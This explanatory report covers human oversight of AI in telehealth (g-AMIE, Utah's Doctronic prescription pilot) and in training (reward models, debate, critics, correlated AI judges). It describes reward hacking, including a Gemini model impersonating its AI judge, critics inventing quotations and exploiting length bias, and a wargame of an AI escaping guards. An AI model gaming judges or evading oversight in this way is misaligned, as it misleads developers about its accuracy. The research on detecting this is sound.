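Telehealth is medical care at a distance, by video, telephone or text. Much of a remote consultation is asking questions and writing down the answers. An AI can do this cheaply at any hour, but a licensed professional usually has to take responsibility for the diagnosis or prescription. Google has tested an AI that interviews patients alone and holds all advice until a doctor approves it. Utah is testing AI systems that may eventually prescribe before any doctor reads the case.

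### An interview at midnight, a doctor in the morning

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. It collects the patient's history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow it. It does not share its conclusions with the patient. A second AI agent reads each reply before it is sent and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice, such as a diagnosis or a recommended treatment.

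After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reads the note and message alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. This is full review done asynchronously, so the patient can have the interview at midnight and the doctor can review it the next morning.

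The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. Actors played each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career family doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note. More experienced doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and a third group of doctors graded the results.

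g-AMIE did better than both groups of people. Its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, according to an AI grader, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career doctors. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as a doctor had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study.

That is the same ratio as in the running example, where checking a $20 task costs $12. A doctor who could see 30 patients a day by text could review about 50. Vedadi and colleagues argue that asynchronous review removes the bottleneck of doctors' availability. Doctors no longer have to be present during the interview, but a service with twice as many patients would still need about twice as many doctors.

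### What the doctors' edits achieved

The reviewing doctor's edits improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 g-AMIE cases (6.7%), made it worse in 13 (21.7%), and did not change its quality in the other 43. Edits helped more often when a person had done the interview, improving the diagnosis in 20% of the early-career doctors' cases and about 17% of the other interviewers' cases. This fits the earlier evidence that people improve work weaker than their own but struggle to improve work that is better.

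On average, the doctors thought 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant change, most often in the plan, where they added tests or recommended more urgent care. They also corrected false details. In one case, g-AMIE had missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Such errors were about as common in the human interviewers' notes.

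The graders, however, found no significant improvement in the plans either, possibly because reviewers and graders wanted different things from a note. g-AMIE wrote long notes, and reviewers often shortened them, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis. A grader might mark down such a cut even though it wouldn't harm the patient, so the count of 13 harmful edits may be too high.

Still, the graders rated the reviewing doctor's decision favourably in only half of the g-AMIE cases. Reviewers may add the most value by refusing to send the message, as happened in four cases. The doctor can then ask the patient new questions in a follow-up consultation, instead of just editing a message based on what the AI has already found out.

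### What actors leave out

The patients were actors following a script, and they didn't get worse while they waited for a doctor, so the experiment couldn't measure the harm from delay. The reviewers had no medical records and couldn't ask the patient a quick question, which several said they wanted to do. They also knew that no real patient depended on them, although they were asked to act as if they were responsible. In practice, reviewers might read more carefully, or less carefully after many cases.

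The comparison is probably unfair to the human interviewers, because doctors are used to giving advice as they go and these doctors had no training in withholding it. The time saving is also uncertain because the two figures come from different studies. g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much older model than today's, so doctors might now have even less to add to its diagnoses.

AMIE, the system on which g-AMIE is based, has since talked to real patients. In the 2026 paper *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic*, Peter Brodeur and colleagues report that 100 adults chatted with it before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, but doctors proposed more practical and cost-effective plans. A person watched every chat live and never had to stop one. Because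 of this supervision and the ordinary appointment that followed, the study doesn't show whether later approval by a doctor would be safe or save time.

### The three phases in Utah

Doctronic launched its prescription pilot at $4 a renewal, which left no money for a doctor's time. The pilot reduces human review in stages. Descriptions of those stages conflict on two points, but the agreement Doctronic and the state signed in October 2025 settles both.

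The first disagreement is about phase two, in which Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check 10% of cases. Under the signed agreement, doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and they do so after the prescription has gone out. The 10% figure resembles the rate in phase three, when they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Reviewing every case afterwards takes as much of the doctors' time as doing so beforehand, so phase two makes the service faster but no cheaper.

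The other disagreement is about when phase one ends. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the signed agreement counts the first 250 patients overall. The state later changed this rule. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, each group of medicines now advances separately, once the service has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves.

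The new rule is much stricter. The drug list in the agreement has at least nine classes, including heart medicines, contraceptives and eye drops. If those are the groups, doctors must approve at least 2,250 renewals in advance before the whole list can move to phase two. The change is sensible, because 250 sound renewals are limited evidence about rare errors, and they are little evidence about blood thinners if most were for allergy tablets. But under this rule, a group of rarely renewed drugs could stay under full review for years.

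### What happened to the first requests

Doctors at Doctronic reviewed every request in the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. According to TechTarget, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second doctor then looked at those cases. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

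| AI's decision | Doctors' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overcautious | 87 |

If the service had relied on escalation alone, doctors would have seen 280 requests instead of 1,000. The AI would have renewed 65 prescriptions (6.5% of requests) for which the first doctor wanted more information. In 22 of those cases, the second doctor didn't approve the renewal either.

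Having doctors review only escalated requests would reduce their time by a smaller proportion than their caseload, because escalated requests are presumably harder. Suppose a routine renewal takes two minutes to review, an escalated one takes five, and a doctor's time costs $120 an hour. Full review would then add $5.68 to the cost of the average request, while reviewing only escalated requests would add $2.80. Randomly checking 10% of the AI's renewals would add another 29 cents. Even the cheaper arrangements would require a price above $4, unless patients paid separately for the doctor.

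Reading the 720 routine renewals costs $2,880 in this example, or about $130 for each of the 22 that neither doctor approved. If those renewals would do more than $130 of harm on average, full review is worth paying for, even though it more than doubles the price of the service. One $13,000 hospital stay per 100 such renewals would reach that average. But most requests for more information probably prevent no harm. The Utah Office of AI Policy reports that in the first three months, Doctronic classed its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst, and nobody reported a serious safety incident.

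Doctronic could save about 87 cents more per request if its AI were less cautious and stopped escalating the 87 cases that didn't need a doctor. But the AI escalated those cases because it couldn't tell them apart from the 193 that did, so a looser threshold would probably let some of the 193 go without review too. The state says its agreements ensure that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but that is hard to achieve when the company pays for the doctor's time.

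### Does agreement mean the AI is safe?

The 91% figure can't show how many bad renewals Doctronic's doctors would catch, just as the radiologists' agreement with their AI couldn't show how many errors they would catch. Doctronic's doctors asked for more information in 9% of cases, which shows only that they were reading at least some of the requests. Better tests would be to plant errors or to have a doctor judge each case before seeing the AI's recommendation.

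The doctors also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so the doctors and the AI could miss the same danger. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the national prescription network records which medicines a patient has collected, but does not reliably record their laboratory results, blood pressure, recent diagnoses or pregnancy.

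Doctronic employs the reviewing doctors, so the state has started an independent review. An outside team has also tried to misuse the system and found potential weaknesses. The office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

### The doctors' case against the pilot

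In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It also argued that a doctor must reassess the patient for each refill, and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

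The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), said that a doctor was still approving every renewal. Officials invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. The doctor's review was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it did not show whether the later phases would be safe, which worried the doctors most.

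In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe, effective and fair. It argued that the AI's agreement with doctors doesn't establish safety, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. It also warned of automation bias, in which doctors trust a computer's recommendation too much. That concern weakens the case for full review too, because doctors who do this give patients less protection in phase one than officials assume.

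Part of the dispute is over how carefully doctors review ordinary renewals. The board describes a careful reassessment, while the state says in its memorandum that covering doctors often work through queues of refill requests with little individual review. Utah also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of many medicines without the prescriber's approval. If normal practice is that cursory, patients lose less than the board fears when a doctor no longer approves each renewal. But the state acknowledges that there is little national data on how closely doctors read these requests, and that missing medical history matters most in long-term illness, which is Doctronic's main business.

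The state considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or arrange a free video visit. It decided against this because the rule could exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. It recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record why patients decline. A patient who declines could still get a renewal even if no doctor has seen a recent blood test.

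The memorandum did propose tighter rules for particular drugs. It recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list, and the state has since done so. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding and send any patient who reported one to a doctor. Patients on these drugs would start with a 30-day supply and see a doctor after about 90 days. Scheduled visits usefully supplement random checks because they give every patient a chance to have outdated treatment corrected. They can catch harm that builds up slowly, but they would come too late for someone who starts bleeding in the first week.

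The state also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped many claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and exempting renewals from the cap. With a cap that low, the company would have little financial reason to pay for review, since patients would bear almost all the harm from its errors.

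### Utah's newer pilots

In July 2026, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after launch. Its first year would end in October, and the state had to decide whether to extend it.

Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots. Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. Nolla Health, which began in September, goes further and lets an AI issue a patient's first prescription, but only for topical treatments for acne that isn't severe. It starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The state has also approved August AI for routine refills and Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy, but neither had started by early October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah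 Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| Pilot | Doctor approves first | Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per group of medicines | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla | 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Sample each week |

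To advance, Legion must meet a standard set by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. It must agree with doctors on more than 98% of requests in the first stage, which allows at most four disagreements in 250, and more than 99% in the second, which allows at most nine in 1,000. Doctronic's agreement with the office uses the same kind of benchmark but sets no pass mark. At its early rate of 91%, Doctronic would have about 22 disagreements in 250 renewals. Counting only cases that neither doctor approved, it would have seven or eight, still more than the four Legion is allowed.

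The drawback of a strict pass mark is that the company employs the doctors whose agreement it needs. It advances faster if they approve everything than if they review carefully. The state's audits would have to check the quality of the reviews as well as the agreement rate.

Nolla's first stage is shorter than the others, even though a first prescription involves more judgement than a refill. This makes sense if mistakes with acne creams do little harm and patients can stop using the creams. Review is also daily, so when a doctor finds a mistake, it should usually be within about a day. The AI can choose only from approved treatments, and Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

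Even with state approval, these systems may also need permission from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission.

### Emergencies can't wait for a reviewer

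The Utah pilots exclude emergency care and patients whose condition is unstable. But a man who asks for more blood-pressure tablets may mention that his chest has hurt since lunch, and the AI then has to recognise that the request is no longer routine. Legion's system must pass a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or severe side effects.

AI systems can miss such cases. In the 2026 paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave OpenAI's health service 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. Some versions included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication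 of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The 52% depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose, and many of the answers concerned versions of the same case, so it is not an error rate for ordinary use. The AI also had no chance to ask questions about the written cases, and newer models may do better. The pattern is still worrying, because the AI did well on emergencies that many people would recognise themselves and worse on some that they might not.

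Suppose a woman with early ketoacidosis describes her symptoms at 9 p.m., and the AI tells her to see a doctor within two days. A doctor who starts reviewing the night's chats at 8 a.m. may spot the mistake at once, but she will already have gone 11 hours without treatment. In the earlier formula for review after release, this case has a very high harm per hour, and much of the harm is permanent.

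Holding the AI's advice until morning wouldn't help her either, because she would spend the night at home waiting for a reply, which is almost exactly what the wrong advice told her to do. Full review protects her only if the reviewer answers within minutes. Vedadi and colleagues describe one service that tries to do this, a chatbot called Mo from the telehealth company Alan. Mo excludes high-risk conversations and has a doctor rate every reply within 15 minutes, which requires a doctor on duty whenever the chatbot is available.

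A later reviewer also can't see the answer to a question the AI never asked. In the g-AMIE experiment, the AI covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the case writers had listed, compared with 40% for the early-career doctors and 51.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A good clinician wouldn't ask about every item on such a list, but if a missing question matters, the reviewer has to notice the gap and contact the patient, which takes still more time.

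An AI should therefore be free to send someone to hospital without waiting for approval. A rule against individual medical advice can prevent this. g-AMIE's definition of advice includes referrals, so a strict reading would stop it from telling a patient to go to an emergency department. A system with this rule needs an explicit exception for emergencies, and it should tell every patient at the start which symptoms mean they should call an ambulance instead of waiting for a reply.

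The drawback is false alarms. If an unnecessary hospital visit costs $2,000 and a missed emergency does $100,000 of harm, the AI should send anyone with more than a 2% chance of an emergency to the hospital. Among patients right at that threshold, 49 of every 50 would make the trip unnecessarily. A doctor who could speak to these patients within a few minutes would spare many of them the trip, so a telehealth service with little money for human review may get the most from that money by keeping a doctor on call for them.

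## Can a few human judgements supervise the training of powerful AI?

The services in the previous sections run on already trained AI models. Training a model also needs human judgement, because somebody has to decide which of its outputs are good. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output gets a score (the reward), and training adjusts the model to produce more outputs like those that scored well. If a training run needed a million human scores and each took a minute, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to provide them.

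Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called this the problem of scalable oversight. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. The ideal score is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can inspect it that thoroughly after every attempt. A quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, rewards a robot that hides the mess under a rug. They suggested combining a few careful evaluations with many quick ones, and learning when the quick ones are reliable.

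### Seven hundred comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a few human judgements could supervise the training of AI on simulated robots and Atari video games. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the AI did. For each judgement, a person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually in three to five seconds. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by scoring the clips. The AI then trained on the reward model's scores, which cost almost nothing to produce, and its new behaviour supplied clips for the next comparisons.

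If the reward model gives two clips scores of a and b, it predicts a probability of e^a / (e^a + e^b) that a person will prefer the first. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The method assumes that people answer at random one time in ten, so that a single mistake doesn't distort the scores.

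People made 700 comparisons for the robot tasks, which takes less than an hour at that speed. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about an hour of human time. Developers now use the same idea, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train language models to follow instructions.

The weakness of a reward model is that training amplifies its mistakes. Suppose a model's first 1,000 answers include 300 right ones, 690 ordinary wrong ones, and ten wrong ones that the reward model scores above the right ones. The reward model is mistaken about only 1% of the answers, but training makes the AI produce more answers like those ten because they score highest. Researchers call this reward hacking. It makes a reward model much riskier than the random samples described earlier, where the AI doesn't change in response to the reviewer's mistakes.

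Christiano and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting new comparisons throughout training. If the AI found a trick that the reward model overrated, the trick would appear in the clips people compared, and they could reject it. But this works only if people can see that the behaviour is bad.

Some developers replace the human rater with an AI judge, which is cheaper but has the same weakness. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the model's accuracy, which fell while its reward kept rising. The model learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000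 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Models can also fool AI judges without such obvious tricks. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), models learned to exploit AI judges of mathematics with ordinary wrong solutions, so a developer who searched the outputs for strange behaviour would have found nothing.

### What the person still has to judge

More ratings don't help if people can't tell a good output from a bad one. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment on this problem. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on hard questions than the assistant alone or people without it. Other proposals also use AI to make the judgement easier, but they differ in what the person has to judge.

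An AI critic reads another model's output and points out flaws, and a person decides whether the flaws are real. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained critics to review computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the AI's critique to a human one in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", but they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. These results are out of date as a measure of what critics can do, but it still makes sense for the AI to search for problems, which is slow for a person, and for the person to reject the false alarms.

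Another approach splits a task into parts that people can check. Someone who can't judge a 300-page report might be able to judge a summary of one chapter, and could then use AI trained on chapter summaries to help judge the whole report. Recursive reward modelling builds on this idea, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a hierarchy of reward models that ultimately rests on human judgement. A process reward model instead scores each step of an AI's reasoning. The evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a step is often right or wrong by itself. Splitting works less well when the mistake is in how the parts fit together, as when two sensible clauses of a contract contradict each other. Checking steps also requires the AI to show them, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard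 problems without visible reasoning.

In weak-to-strong training, people or a weaker AI label examples as well as they can, and a stronger model trains on those imperfect labels. Developers hope the stronger model will learn the task and not the labeller's mistakes. If a labeller gets 20% of cases wrong at random, the mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn. But if the labeller always prefers the more confident answer, the model can learn to sound confident. Experiments show that weak supervision can bring out abilities the supervisor lacks. On tasks that nobody can check, though, developers can't easily tell whether the model has learned the right answers or the labeller's habits.

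As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no known documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. The argument for these protocols therefore depends on theory and experiments, and debate is the protocol with the most of both.

### One step out of a million

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AIs through debate in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, a person judges who wins, and training rewards the winner. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that honesty would be the best way to win.

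The person only needs to understand the point on which the debaters end up disagreeing, not the whole question. Suppose one AI writes a large change to a program, and another says that a function in it returns the wrong value for one input. The first AI traces what the function does, and the second disputes one step, which depends on the version of a software library. The person can look up which version the company uses without reading the rest of the code.

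Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much a judge must read to settle a debate between two AIs. One AI writes out every step of a calculation, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation of N simple steps, the judge reads at most log₂(N) + 3 bits (yes-or-no symbols), which is about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. Most of those bits give the location of the disputed step. The result applies to precisely defined problems and assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

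Most work that needs human oversight is less precise. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers tasks such as drafting a contract, where the right answer depends on human judgement. It proves that the number of human judgements per debate can stay constant however long the work is, so a person might read only a few sentences of a contract, whether it has ten pages or a thousand. The honest debater also needs only a realistic amount of computing, even if its opponent has unlimited computing.

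The main assumption is that the AI can write out a complete argument that people would accept if they had time to check every step. The debaters must also be able to predict how people would judge a step. The theory defines the right answer by human judgement, so if people consistently make a mistake, the method treats it as correct.

The theory also limits only the human checking needed for each debate, so the total still grows with the number of debates. If a developer ran a million debates and a person spent one minute judging each, the work would again take about eight years. The developer could train an AI judge to imitate people's verdicts, but the debaters might then learn to exploit that judge.

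### A flaw that nobody can find

Writing out a complete argument takes a lot of work, so the debaters could split a claim into smaller claims and examine only one of them. But a dishonest AI can split a claim so that nobody can find the flaw. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest AI says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of the ten claims is false, but an honest opponent can't tell which, and will probably challenge a true one and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

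Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and another, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. The prover must then pick a part with a wrong estimate and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. If one of ten parts is false and neither AI knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will usually pick a true part, where the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If it splits that part in the same way, the next estimate will be only about one point too low, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

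Under these rules, a dishonest prover can't win on average against an estimator with somewhat more computing power. An honest prover can win if it knows the answers to all its smaller claims and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't overturn the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it holds unless about a quarter of the favourable ones are wrong. By contrast, an argument that needs all of its 50 steps to be right fails about 64% of the time if each step independently has a 2% chance of being wrong.

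The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so it is safe but can't help with every problem. The estimator's workload can also grow more than eightfold with each extra part, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The stability condition is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem that a July 2026 revision corrects.

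Human mistakes matter a great deal when one small check decides the debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for both how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. If people misjudge the decisive step 10% of the time, a single judge gives the wrong verdict in 10% of debates. A majority of three judges is wrong in 2.8%, provided they err independently.

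### People as judges

In early experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. It helped less when the judge had all the information, so part of the benefit probably came from finding evidence rather than from testing arguments.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half of them started with a false belief. In the main debate condition, people read two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing for opposite statements, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, which was false half the time, their accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

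This is a real benefit, but 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for those who felt more confident, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Confident judges were also more reliable. In a pooled sample, 75% of verdicts with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, but only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. A developer who used only those verdicts would need nearly four times as many judges.

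Training can tolerate an unreliable judge if the mistakes are random, because the honest side still wins more often over many debates. Mistakes that a debater can cause deliberately are more dangerous. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories, with one AI accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add length, jargon, logical fallacies or a misleading emphasis on early information. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

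The researchers used only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric would probably have less effect. But training also selects whatever sways the judge, and it can draw on far more variations than the researchers tried. The effect might be smaller if both debaters learned the same tricks, which the experiment didn't test.

### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent could stop a model from exploiting its AI judge. They trained a critic alongside the model that solved the mathematics problems, and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. The critic raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, about 45% of the way to the 77.3% the solver reached when the researchers rewarded it for answers they knew to be right.

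Accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. This is the more useful result because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when a model has started to get worse, and so can't stop training at the best moment. Even when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict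 them. No people judged these debates, and mathematics has clear right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a few human judgements would be enough for work such as policy advice.

A critic helps only some judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model acted as solver and critic, and the weaker one judged the answers. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge often summarised the critic's view instead of checking it. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds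 of argument made no measurable difference.

Results varied just as much among the AI judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. A developer should test each combination of critic and judge on problems with known answers before using it in training.

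It is also unclear how well this will work as models improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent. In one, the guard looks for a harmful flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program, and in another, the guard judges a debate. They rated the models on a chess-style scale, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about ten games in eleven. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest opponent were 400 points above the first guard in general ability.

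| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (find the hidden enemy in a group) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code (find the flaw in a program) | 10.0% |
| Wargames (stop a simulated AI from escaping) | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but its figure is hardly encouraging, since a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time. The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed, and three steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. The figures are a poor forecast for today's models because they come from trend lines for older models, which acted as opponents only because a prompt told them to. They are more useful as a warning that success in one kind of oversight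 may not carry over to another.

### Do two reviewers miss the same errors?

Many of these proposals use one AI to check another, and they work best if the two make different mistakes. Suppose one reviewer misses 11% of errors and another misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 3.3% (0.11 × 0.30). If the second reviewer misses everything the first one misses, it adds nothing, and together they still miss 11%.

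The evidence suggests the truth is between these extremes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. With that correlation, about 6.3% of errors would get past both reviewers in the example, nearly twice as many as if the reviewers were independent. A second reviewer is still worth having, but multiplying the two miss rates greatly overstates the benefit.

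Adding more judges soon helps very little because judges share errors. Hossain and colleagues calculate that their ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. By the same formula, n / (1 + 0.21(n − 1)), even an unlimited number of such judges would provide less information than five independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system seemed significantly better only if the researchers ignored the shared errors.

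Some pairs of models share more mistakes than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared mistakes between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. It is therefore convenient for a developer to judge its next model with its previous one, but doing so makes shared mistakes more likely.

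Using a different type of AI may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which choose from fixed options. The two types tended to be wrong about the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. Human raters may have disagreed about some of these cases, so the AI judges weren't necessarily wrong about all of them. Mixing models did help in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. When seven AI judges discussed a debate, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% if the judges were different models, but fell slightly if they were copies of the same one.

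People can also miss the same problems an AI misses. In Anthropic's permission experiment, human testers stopped 13.6% of all dangerous commands, but only six of the 116 (5%) that the automated check missed.

Errors that two reviewers both miss do the most damage in training. A service that uses two reviewers lets these errors through, but a model in training can learn to produce more of them. A developer can measure the overlap by giving both reviewers the same planted errors and counting how many both miss. This takes many examples. With 100 planted errors, independent reviewers would both miss about three and correlated reviewers about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, the numbers would be about 33 and 63.

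Developers also have to decide where to use the few human judgements they have. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that an AI rater was more accurate than people when its confidence was high and less accurate when it was low, which supports sending people the cases where the AI is unsure. As with escalation triggers, people also need to check a random sample of the rest, because two AI reviewers may confidently approve the same wrong answer. If the model is wrong 4% of the time and both reviewers miss the same 6.3% of its errors, about one approved output in 380 is wrong. A person would have to read more than 1,100 approved outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these errors.

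## When should a person check even if it costs more than it saves?

In the running example, a firm saves money by checking outputs if an uncaught error would cost it more than about $449. But a firm can do this calculation correctly and still check too little, because much of the harm from an error may fall on other people. The calculation also covers only errors. It leaves out whether someone deserved a hearing before a correct refusal, and whether anyone will still be able to check the AI's work in five years.

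### When other people bear the harm

If the firm pays for only 30% of the harm its errors do, an error that does $1,000 of harm costs it $300. It therefore doesn't check, even though full review would cut the total cost to everyone from $40.50 to $25.06 a task. The firm starts checking only when an error does about $1,500 of harm. Doctronic's original cap on its liability would have given it a similar incentive not to check.

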